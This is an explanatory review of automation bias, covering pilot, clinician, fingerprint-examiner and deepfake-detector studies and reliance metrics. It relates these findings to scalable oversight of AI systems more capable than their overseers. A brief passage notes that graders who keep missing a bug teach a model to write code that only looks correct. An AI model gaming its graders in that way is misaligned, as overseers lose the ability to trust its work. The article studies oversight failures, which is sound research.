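# Automation bias in AI-assisted verification and what it implies for scalable oversight

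## Human reviewers, AI detectors and the problem of overseeing stronger AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without enough checking. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits and later in hospitals. It now concerns anyone who judges material with the help of an AI tool that is sometimes wrong. It also bears on the newer problem of how people can keep judging the work of AI systems that have become better at it than they are.

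Suppose a stranger sends a news agency a photograph of a burning ministry, and a picture editor, the reviewer (the person who makes the judgement), has ten minutes before the story goes out. An AI detector (a tool that scores or labels an item, for example as synthetic, false or rule-breaking) gives a 91% chance that the image is synthetic. The editor could also check the shadows, the lettering on the street signs and other pictures of the same building, or phone someone in the city, but these checks take time and the score is already on the screen. If the photograph is real and the editor drops it because of the score, the agency loses a true story. If the photograph is fake and the score is 8%, the editor may publish it without making the phone call.

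Such signals can be wrong by accident or because someone deliberately made them wrong. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, examines the main alternatives to detectors: signed records of a file's origin, hidden watermarks and digital fingerprints. It describes "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic and synthetic content look authentic. It adds that even a valid record of origin proves only who signed the content, not that the content is true. So the editor cannot leave the decision to the tool, but would be foolish to ignore it if it is usually right.

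### What scalable oversight is for

Developers of large AI models depend on human judgement during training and evaluation. In training, people compare or grade a model's answers, and the process pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In evaluation, people decide whether the finished model works well enough and behaves safely enough to release. Both steps assume that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A grader who misses a bug rewards the model for code that only looks right, and if graders repeatedly miss the same kind of bug, the model learns to write it.

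The assumption weakens as models improve. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a "dependency trap" in which people want AI most in fields where expert judgement is scarce or unreliable, but need that judgement to know whether the AI is reliable there. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with AI help. Google DeepMind calls this amplified oversight. The argument for AI help is that outputs get longer and harder to follow while human ability stays roughly the same, but an AI assistant can improve along with the system under review.

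Researchers have proposed several forms of this help. In debate, which Irving and colleagues put forward in 2018, two copies of a powerful model argue against each other and a weaker judge picks the winner. In self-critique, a model points out flaws in its own answer. In recursive reward modelling, models that have learned human preferences help supply the feedback for more capable models. Debate works only if true arguments have a systematic advantage in persuading the judge, which depends partly on the psychology of judges. Recchia and colleagues suspect that even highly trained evaluators will start by assuming that the model is extremely competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. They also found that researchers had studied automation bias widely in other settings but rarely in oversight.

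### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when the editor drops the real photograph. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the editor runs the fake. Mosier and colleagues trace both to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes when discussing hiring software.

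Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the design in detail. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed points on a map, and watched gauges that occasionally went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and made recommendations that the instruments contradicted on another six.

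Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (about 65%). Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23% followed all six.

The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right so often. (Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), which brought the study to the industry, gave the alarming percentages but not the overall scores.) A tool can therefore raise average accuracy while making people much worse on the items where it fails. The students also underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They relied on it heavily anyway, which is a reason for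 caution about using trust questionnaires to predict what reviewers will do.

Professional pilots showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Aviation Today reported that virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message in a simulated flight. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

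*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 article on the ethics of the subject, distinguishes between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine without consulting easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The distinction matters because prompting a reviewer to look again might cure the weak form but would do little for the strong one.

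The next large body of evidence came from medicine, and it offers a better comparison for wrong advice. In the doctoral thesis *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard (2012) reviewed studies of software that advises clinicians and pooled four of them, three on reading electrocardiograms and one on spotting errors in drug orders. Each had a control group that worked on the same material without the software. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Clinicians made wrong decisions in 231 of 427 cases (54%) with wrong advice and in 172 of 407 (42%) without any advice. Most of the mistakes that followed bad advice would therefore probably have happened without it. A count of how often people agree with a wrong machine overstates the harm unless it is compared with the unassisted baseline, which is the accuracy of comparable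 reviewers on the same items without AI help.

Goddard also collected studies that recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system. In 6% to 11% of cases, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one. These systems, too, could help on balance. In one study, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians switched from right to wrong in 7% of cases.

More recent figures can look much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem credible. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.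 For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. If the correct suggestions also raised accuracy, the drop relative to unaided reading would be smaller than these gaps. The AI was also a simulation with a high error rate, so these numbers do not carry over directly to a clinic.

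In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, published in *AI & Society*, Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. They included only studies that focus on automation bias or over-reliance, so the review cannot show how common the problem is in ordinary work, but it is more useful on causes and remedies. They conclude that explaining an AI's output often makes the system more acceptable to users without making their decisions more accurate, while greater effort at verification does reduce complacency. They also cite earlier reviews which found that people trust a system unduly more often when its output is hard to verify, and check it less when it is highly accurate. Both findings are a problem for oversight, because stronger AI systems are right more often and their mistakes tend to be harder to find.

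Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, names automation bias and requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets their overseers remain aware of it. After a 2026 amendment, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the duty to enable this awareness falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system.

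### How confirmation bias differs

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. It stems from the reviewer's own opinion, whereas automation bias stems from the machine's output. An editor who already suspects the photograph will take a score of 91% as proof and dismiss a score of 8%. Automation bias cannot explain the second reaction, because there the editor trusts the machine too little. Romeo and Conti likewise argue that AI users in general may rely too much on a model that agrees with them and too little on one that could correct them.

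The two biases are hard to tell apart once the reviewer has seen the AI's answer. A reviewer who finds the answer plausible and then looks for evidence may be deferring to the AI, or may have come to believe the answer and be defending it like any other belief. Recchia and colleagues expect both biases in oversight, because evaluators will often see the model's output before or during the evaluation, or will guess what it is. An experiment can partly separate the two biases by recording the reviewer's opinion before showing the AI's answer.

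### Three kinds of reviewer

Forensic examiners decide whether two traces come from the same source, or whether a recording is what someone says it is. A fingerprint examiner may search a database for a smudged mark from a crime scene, using software that lists candidates by similarity. The examiner then compares the prints and reports an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Examiners of images and video may work with a detector's score or a map of suspicious regions. Young and colleagues would also show forensic investigators weak signals of a file's origin that the researchers consider unsuitable for the public, which assumes that investigators can avoid giving those signals too much weight. Examiners seldom learn whether their conclusions were correct. A conviction does not settle the question, since the court may have relied on the examiner's own report. The main exception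 is proficiency tests, in which the organisers know the answer.

Fact-checkers decide whether a public claim is true, false, misleading or impossible to settle, and publish their reasons. Their software picks out claims worth checking, matches them to earlier fact-checks and retrieves documents. Systems built on language models can also propose a verdict and write an explanation for it. Fact-checkers sometimes find out they were wrong when an official figure is published or the person who took a photograph comes forward. But that feedback is slow, and it comes more often for claims that someone cares enough to dispute.

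Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules and whether to remove it, restrict it or leave it up. A classifier gives them a score or the name of the rule that the post may have broken. Often it also determines which posts reach a moderator at all, so some omissions happen because no moderator sees the post. Appeals and quality audits provide some feedback, but this is mostly a second person's reading of the same rule, and in a borderline case of harassment there may be no further fact to discover.

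Laux and Ruschemeier see a legal difficulty in this. Proving that automation bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the right decision was, which is difficult or impossible for many decisions. Experimenters avoid the problem by using items whose answers they already know, so most of the quantitative evidence on these three jobs comes from experiments rather than the workplace.

### From verification to oversight

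Each part of the editor's situation corresponds to a part of scalable oversight. The photograph corresponds to the output of a powerful AI system, such as an answer, a program or a plan. The detector corresponds to the AI assistant that critiques the output or argues about it, and the editor to the human overseer. Like the editor, the overseer has limited time and an assistant that is right more often than not, and usually doesn't find out the truth later.

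If overseeing stronger AI is similar enough to the reviewers' tasks in these experiments, the results suggest how oversight could fail. Overseers would approve faulty work because the assistant recommended it or raised no objection. They would also dismiss the assistant's sound objections when these conflicted with what they already believed. It is unclear how similar the two situations are, mainly because reviewers in most of these experiments could have made some progress on their own, while an overseer of a much stronger system might make none.

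## How over-reliance and under-reliance are measured

Suppose reviewers working without AI judge 70% of news images correctly, and a detector is right on 80 of 100 test images. Two reviewers then judge the same 100 images with the detector's help. Reviewer A correctly judges 72 of the 80 images the detector got right and 6 of the 20 it got wrong. Reviewer B correctly judges 64 of the 80 and 14 of the 20, so both reviewers score 78.

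| | Detector right (80 images) | Detector wrong (20 images) | All 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted reviewers | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 |
| Reviewer A | 72 (90%) | 6 (30%) | 78 |
| Reviewer B | 64 (80%) | 14 (70%) | 78 |
| Detector alone | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80 |

On cases the detector gets wrong, A scores 40 points lower than a reviewer who has no detector, while B scores no lower. This difference would matter a great deal if the detector's accuracy changed. If forgers learned to fool the detector half the time and both reviewers kept their habits, A would score 60 and B 75. If the detector were right 95% of the time, A would lead by 87 to about 80.

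Three formulas bring out the difference:

- **Over-reliance** = unassisted accuracy − assisted accuracy, on items where the AI is wrong. This is 40 points for A and zero for B.
- **Under-reliance** = the share of items that the reviewer gets wrong although the AI is right. This is 10% for A and 20% for B.
- **Complementarity** holds if assisted accuracy > the higher of unassisted accuracy and the AI's own accuracy. Neither reviewer achieves it, because the detector alone scores 80.

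*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on checking facts in AI output, uses the first two. Only the over-reliance formula subtracts a baseline, so a reviewer who ignored the detector completely would show no over-reliance but 30% under-reliance.

Many researchers use a simpler measure of over-reliance. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) gives the usual definition, that people over-rely whenever they agree with an AI that is wrong. By that definition, B would be over-relying on 30% of the detector's mistakes, which overstates the harm. The same measure would have overstated the harm in Goddard's clinical studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, but only about five measured how accuracy changed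 compared with having no advice.

The baseline must also come from the same items, because items the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on questions where the AI had low confidence. Without assistance, they answered 43.5% correctly where the AI was right and 19.3% where it was wrong. One form of assistance raised the 19.3% to 24.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing that 24.6% with the pooled baseline of about 28% would wrongly suggest that accuracy fell. The paper treats the much larger gain on the questions the AI got right, 17.4 points, as a sign of over-reliance. By the baseline formula it isn't one, because accuracy did not fall on the questions the AI got wrong.

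### Counting changes of mind

A baseline taken from other people cannot show whether a particular reviewer changed a particular answer because of the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask each person for an answer, show the AI's advice, and ask again. They calculate two rates from the items on which the first answer and the advice disagree:

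- **Relative AI reliance** = items on which the reviewer began wrong and adopted correct advice ÷ all items on which the reviewer began wrong and the advice was correct.
- **Relative self-reliance** = items on which the reviewer began right and resisted wrong advice ÷ all items on which the reviewer began right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose A and B both started with the unassisted answers in the table and changed an answer only when the detector disagreed. Each was initially wrong on 24 of the images that the detector got right. A switched to the correct answer on 16 of them (67%) and B on 8 (33%). Each was initially right on 14 of the images that the detector got wrong. A kept the correct answer on 6 of them (43%) and B on all 14.

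In the experiment, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The experimenters picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the 71.9% of wrong advice that participants resisted as evidence that people could recognise it, but the similar switching rates look more like a general reluctance to switch. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. They switched to correct advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.6% of the time. The highlights may have helped them tell the two apart, but with standard errors of about three points on each rate, this is suggestive at best.

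The switching measures leave out every item on which the first answer and the advice agree, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the AI had any influence. They therefore miss an important kind of harm. An editor who wrongly takes a fake photograph for a real one, and then sees a reassuring score of 8%, may cancel the phone call that would have exposed it. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) describes a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that labels such cases "detrimental reliance". However, the scheme's measure of automation bias also counts only disagreements. It divides the odds of abandoning a right answer for wrong advice by the odds of keeping it, both calculated over all items. A result above 1 indicates a harmful influence. A, with 8 answers abandoned and 6 kept out of 100, gets (8/92) ÷ (6/94), or about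 1.4, while B gets zero.

Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's output can also change how much they rely on it. Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, note that this step may reduce over-reliance by itself and can produce under-reliance. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this step, so the experiments' results may understate how readily people follow an AI whose score is on the screen from the start.

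### Relying the wrong amount, or on the wrong items

A and B each disagree with the detector at first on 38 images. The detector is right on 24 of these and the reviewer is right on the other 14. A reviewer who always knew which side to take would switch on the 24 and score 94, missing only the 6 images that both the reviewer and the detector get wrong. A switches on 24 images, which is the ideal number, but on 8 of them A's first answer was right. B switches on only 8 images, and the detector is right on all of them. A needs help telling good advice from bad, while B could improve just by following the detector's advice more often.

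Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this distinction into a general method. They define a reviewer's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the reviewer's own. They then compare four scores:

- R₀ is the better of always following the AI and never following it, here 80.
- R is the best score possible for someone who chooses between the two answers item by item and makes ideal use of the information available, here 94.
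- Rᵐ is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the reviewer does, but on the best-chosen items.
- B is the reviewer's actual score, here 78.

Reliance loss is (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀), and discrimination loss is (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀). Reviewer A follows the detector the right number of times, so Rᵐ is 94, reliance loss is zero and discrimination loss is 16/14, or 1.14. For reviewer B, Rᵐ is 78, so reliance loss is 1.14 and discrimination loss is zero. Each reviewer's nonzero loss exceeds 1 because both do worse than they would by always following the detector.

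Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as an overall level of reliance that is too high. By that definition A does not over-rely, even though A falls 40 points below the unassisted baseline on the detector's mistakes. Studies that report "over-reliance" can therefore easily be measuring different things.

Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but this caused very little loss (the reliance loss). Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions (the discrimination loss). Telling people the AI's average accuracy may help them decide when to follow it, as well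 as how often. In another dataset, on fake hotel reviews, people who saw the AI's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than people who saw highlighted words, with a similar reliance loss. Guo and colleagues accept that an intervention aimed at one loss will probably affect the other. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) links reliance loss to trust, and discrimination loss to awareness of how far the AI's evidence overlaps with the reviewer's.

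A combined score can improve without people getting any better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

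The method's weak point is R, because a score of 94 is possible only if something in the images or the advice indicates whether the reviewer or the detector is right when they disagree. Without such a clue, a reviewer who is right 70% of the time does best by always following the detector, which is right 80% of the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by what the reviewer could reasonably have expected. Always following the detector counts as a mistake on 20 images when reliance is outcome-graded, even though it may be the right strategy.

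### What a flag is worth

What a reviewer can reasonably expect depends partly on how common the problem is. Take 1,000 images, of which 100 are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 10% of the real images. It therefore flags 90 fakes and 90 real images, and half of its 180 flags are wrong. Mikhaylova and colleagues write the same calculation as Bayes' rule:

P(fake, given a flag) = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

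Recall is the share of fakes the detector catches, and the base rate is the share of all images that are fake. The numbers here give 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%.

People often ignore the base rate and take the 90% as the chance that a flagged image is fake. Mikhaylova and colleagues propose that much over-reliance is this mistake, known as base-rate neglect, but they have not yet tested the idea. Doctors make the same mistake. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of breast cancer screening. If 1% of women screened have cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of the women it flags have cancer. Counting whole cases, as with the 1,000 images, is one way to make the base rate harder to overlook.

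A flag raises the chance that an image is fake from 10% to 50%, while the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1% (10 of 820). An editor who drops every flagged image loses 90 real ones and publishes 10 fakes. That editor is right 90% of the time, the same as one who ignores the detector and publishes everything. The detector is more useful for choosing which images to check. By phoning about the 180 flagged images, the editor can catch 90 of the 100 fakes without checking the other 820. If the calls settle whether each image is real, the editor will correctly overrule half of the flags, although a simple count of agreement would make this look like distrust.

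Experiments often use a very different mix. If half the images were fake, the same detector's flags would be right 90% of the time, and people who learned to trust them in the laboratory would trust them too much in the newsroom. The AI's training data can have a similar effect. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI's help. When the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases, participants found it harder to judge when to rely on it, and the AI's bias and their own neglect of base rates reinforced each other. It was a small online study of fictitious patients, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

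### Three meanings of calibration

Researchers use "calibration" for three different things. In the first sense, an AI's confidence is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images it rates 70% likely to be fake really are fake. A detector that displayed 90% on each of its 180 flags would be badly calibrated for the newsroom, where half of those flags are wrong, but well calibrated for a test set in which half the images are fake. The displayed confidence often comes from the last layer of a neural network, and people read it as a probability whether or not anyone has checked its calibration. Jain and colleagues instead ran their model 50 times on each item and used the share of valid answers that agreed with the majority as the confidence. If the displayed confidence already reflects the right base rate, the reviewer should not adjust for the base rate again.

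A reviewer's confidence is calibrated if judgements made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Many experiments cannot test this. Schemmer and colleagues, for instance, measured confidence on a seven-point scale, which shows whether advice made people more confident but not whether that confidence was justified. Mikhaylova and colleagues cite evidence that people's confidence moves towards the confidence the AI displays, so a reviewer's certainty after seeing the advice is weak evidence that the advice is correct.

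Calibrated reliance means trusting the AI as much as its accuracy on the item warrants. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that people can follow an AI as often as it is right and still rely on it badly, so the common shortcut of comparing those two overall rates proves little. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, they may be overruling all of its mistakes and scoring 100%, or overruling only its correct answers and scoring 33.3%.

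For stated probabilities, whether the AI's or the reviewer's, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = the average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the image is fake and 0 if it is real. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the 1,000 images, a detector that displays 90% for flagged images and 10% for the rest scores 0.09. A useless detector that displays 10% for every image also scores 0.09, and is perfectly calibrated because 10% of the images are fake. If the first detector displayed the actual proportions of fakes among flagged and unflagged images, 50% and 1.2%, its score would improve to about 0.055. The Brier score therefore reflects both calibration and the ability to tell fakes from real images. It also depends on the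 proportion of fakes, which makes scores from different sets of images hard to compare. The AI's score doesn't measure how well reviewers use its probabilities.

### When the verdict is wrong but the evidence is useful

The reliance measures all sort items by whether the AI's final verdict is right. An assistant that gives more than a score can still help when its verdict is wrong. Suppose it rates a false claim about unemployment as true, but links to the official table that refutes it. A fact-checker who reads the table and rejects the verdict would count as having resisted the AI, although the AI supplied the decisive evidence. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own measure of over-reliance, and say that checking whether each intermediate step was correct would be more accurate. A correct verdict also sometimes comes with a misleading explanation.

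*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) separately records whether people followed the AI's advice, used its explanation or used the underlying evidence. People who said they were more willing to rely on the system followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used its explanations somewhat more (0.26). People who used the evidence more said they were less willing to rely on the system.

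## Forensic examiners working with ranked candidates and image detectors

A detector's score suggests a conclusion, while the software that fingerprint examiners use only ranks candidates and leaves the conclusion to them. The ranking can still affect where examiners look and for how long.

### How a fingerprint search works

The search starts with a latent mark, a print that someone left at a scene, often smudged or incomplete. An Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS) extracts the mark's features, compares them with stored prints from known people, and within seconds returns a ranked list of the most similar candidates, each with a score. The examiner then compares the mark with each candidate.

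A bigger database is more likely to contain the right person's print, but also more likely to contain a stranger's print that closely resembles the crime-scene mark. In 2004 the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings through a fingerprint. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, argue that the remarkable similarity of the two prints contributed to the mistake, and that it took a search through tens of millions of prints to find one so similar. They looked at professional guidelines and dozens of laboratories and found no advice on whether examiners should demand a closer resemblance when a candidate comes from a database search.

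### Moving the true match up and down the list

Dror and Wertheim's main experiment, which also appeared in the *Journal of Forensic Sciences* in 2012, was part of examiners' ordinary casework. Twenty-three working examiners each received 160 latent marks of medium or low quality through the software they used for remote cases, and did not know that they were in a study. Half the marks came with a list of 10 candidates and half with a list of 20, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, even after finding a match.

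About half of the lists (1,832) contained the true match, although in real casework most searches find no match. The experimenters placed the match first, near the top (second or third), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners saw the same mark with the match in different places, so any difference in results between positions could not come from the prints.

Examiners missed the true match 27.4% of the time, either by excluding it or by calling it inconclusive. Its position made little difference:

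| Position of the true match | Share missed |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth or fifteenth | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

Differences of this size could easily be due to chance. But examiners did spend significantly longer on the matching print when it came first than when the same print came lower down the list. The difference held even when the print came last, where the recorded time included the extra clicks needed to submit the list.

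Examiners missed more matches when they spent less time on a comparison, especially when the match was not at the top of the list. In the fitted model, doubling the comparison time lowers the odds of a miss by about a third when the match is lower down and by about a fifth when it is first. Dror and Wertheim conclude that rank causes missed matches, but mainly when examiners are quick. That inference is shaky because they randomised the position of the match but not the time spent on it. Examiners may have been quick with the first candidate because they recognised the match at once, and quick with the fifteenth because they had stopped expecting a match.

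Examiners made only 49 false identifications (0.09% of comparisons), and these clustered in the first two places on the list. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had declared more than one match on the same list. Examiners knew this was impossible, so these were probably misclicks. The other 12 were also mostly near the top of the list.

The most worrying error is choosing a wrong print near the top of the list when the true match is further down. This happened four times in the 20-candidate lists, but all four were among the probable misclicks. A few such errors remained in the 10-candidate lists, too few to show that position had an effect.

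The similarity of the prints could also explain the clustering more simply. The software puts the most similar prints at the top, so an examiner who ignored rank and was misled only by lookalikes would still make most false identifications there. Dror and Wertheim answer that similarity alone would produce errors only on lists without the true match. But when the mark is poor, an examiner can fail to recognise the true match and wrongly identify a lookalike instead.

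Two follow-up experiments of about the same size provide only partial support. In one, the experimenters shuffled some of the lists, and the 31 false identifications again clustered at the top. Similarity could not explain such clustering on the shuffled lists, but the experimenters did not analyze those lists separately. In the other, the position of the true match had no significant effect on missed matches or comparison time, so the main experiment's clearest result did not recur. Spreading the scores further apart had no overall effect on missed matches in either experiment.

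Later accounts tend to overstate the findings. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, write that examiners more often identified whichever print was at the top, whether or not it was the match. The miss rates for true matches do not support this, since they were nearly the same when the match was at the top (26.2%) and at the bottom (26.3%). The original study gives fair evidence that rank can shift an expert's attention, and weaker evidence that the shift leads to wrong conclusions.

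### Why rank works as a cue

Rank influences examiners partly because it is useful. When an AFIS search succeeds, the match is usually the top candidate, and examiners who have worked through hundreds of lists will have noticed this. Looking hardest at the first print is therefore a sensible use of their time. This experience reinforces a general tendency to prefer the first option, which psychologists have found with wines and names on ballot papers even when the order is random.

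One family of psychological models explains why the effect should be larger in quick decisions. In these models, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and an expectation gives one answer a head start. A hurried examiner sets a lower threshold than a careful one, so a head start that covers only a small part of the distance for the careful examiner may cover most of it for the hurried one.

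### Hiding the scores and shuffling the list

Some fingerprint examiners have proposed removing the scores and shuffling the candidates before anyone compares them. Stewart and Kukucka extend the proposal to face recognition, where police software searches for a face from a surveillance camera and returns a similar list.

Their own experiment used 149 American adults from an online panel, not professional examiners. In one task, each participant compared an image of an armed robber with three candidate faces, none of which was the robber's. The faces carried confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which were presented as the software's but assigned at random. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the similarity of the highest-scoring face at 4.21 on average, against 3.58 and 3.20 for the other two.

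The scores did not change whom participants accused. Of the 110 who picked someone, 34.5% chose the face scored 98, 31.8% the face scored 90, and 33.6% the face scored 84. The first candidate always had the highest score, so the effect on similarity ratings may partly be an effect of order.

Biographical details influenced the choice more than the scores did. In a second task, the software's supposed records listed one candidate as having committed similar crimes, another as having been in prison at the time and a third as having served in the military. Among participants who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with the record of similar crimes, against 26.2% and 22.6% for the other two. However, the faces in this task were Black and those in the score task were White, so the difference between the tasks may not be due to the type of information. Participants were also inattentive, with only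 21 of the 149 making fewer than two errors on a six-item check of what they had seen.

Professionals may be more cautious than these participants, but they are not necessarily better trained. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report that found only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it.

Shuffling has a drawback that neither experiment measured well. If the ranking is usually right, hiding it removes useful information and makes the examiner give 20 candidates equal attention. For this reason, Dror and Wertheim did not recommend it. Shuffled lists raised the odds of missing the true match by nearly half in their first follow-up but made no difference in the second. Those examiners didn't know about the shuffling and presumably still treated the order as meaningful. Examiners who knew the order was random might do better.

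A less drastic option is to hide the scores until the examiner has recorded a conclusion, then reveal them and log any change. Stewart and Kukucka note that this might not prevent bias but would make it visible. They also suggest mixing in faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who died before it happened. Any identification of such a face would be a known error, which would give examiners feedback they otherwise rarely get.

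### How accurate detectors and people now are

The first question about an image or video detector is whether it is accurate enough to influence the examiner at all. Young and colleagues speculate that proprietary detectors are right about 95% of the time when the generator is known and nobody has tried to fool the detector. They put publicly available detectors well below that. *GenAI*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, puts the performance loss at 45–50% when detectors move from academic tests to operational use.

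*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 detectors on two sets of 1,000 videos, half of them fake. One set came from an existing benchmark built on YouTube footage. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet, and the researchers used publicly available software to swap faces in the recordings. Each person judged 60 videos from one of the sets.

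| Average accuracy | YouTube footage | Home recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| Individual detectors | 61.0% | 53.7% |
| People combined | 89.0% | 92.8% |
| Detectors combined | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors combined | 94.1% | 92.4% |

The figure for individual detectors averages good and bad ones, but a forensic laboratory would choose a good one. That matters for the YouTube footage, where detectors varied widely. On the home recordings, nearly all were close to chance, so choosing well would have helped little.

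People's confidence was also a better indication of whether they were right than the detectors' confidence was. On the YouTube footage, people averaged 87% confidence when they were right and 74% when they were wrong, compared with 85% and 81% for detectors. But people's ratings of their own ability before the task had no relation to their accuracy.

Postiglione and colleagues stress that people and detectors fail on different videos. When the combined human judgement was confidently wrong, it had usually accepted a fake, whereas the combined detectors' confident errors were real videos rejected as fake. No video produced confident errors from both groups, but such errors were so rare (19 for people and one for detectors on the YouTube footage) that an overlap would have been very unlikely by chance. The gain from combining people and detectors on that footage, from 89.0% to 94.1%, is better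 evidence that their errors differ. Adding the detectors did not improve accuracy on the home recordings. In both cases the researchers averaged judgements that people and detectors had made separately. Nobody saw a detector's output, so the study cannot show whether people would have used it well.

Newer fakes are harder to recognise. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 271 real videos of people speaking in public and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven recent generators that create the whole scene instead of replacing a face. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly technical students, watched five-second clips without sound. They recognised 76.0% of the real videos and 52.6% of the fakes. On two collections made mostly with older techniques, they recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

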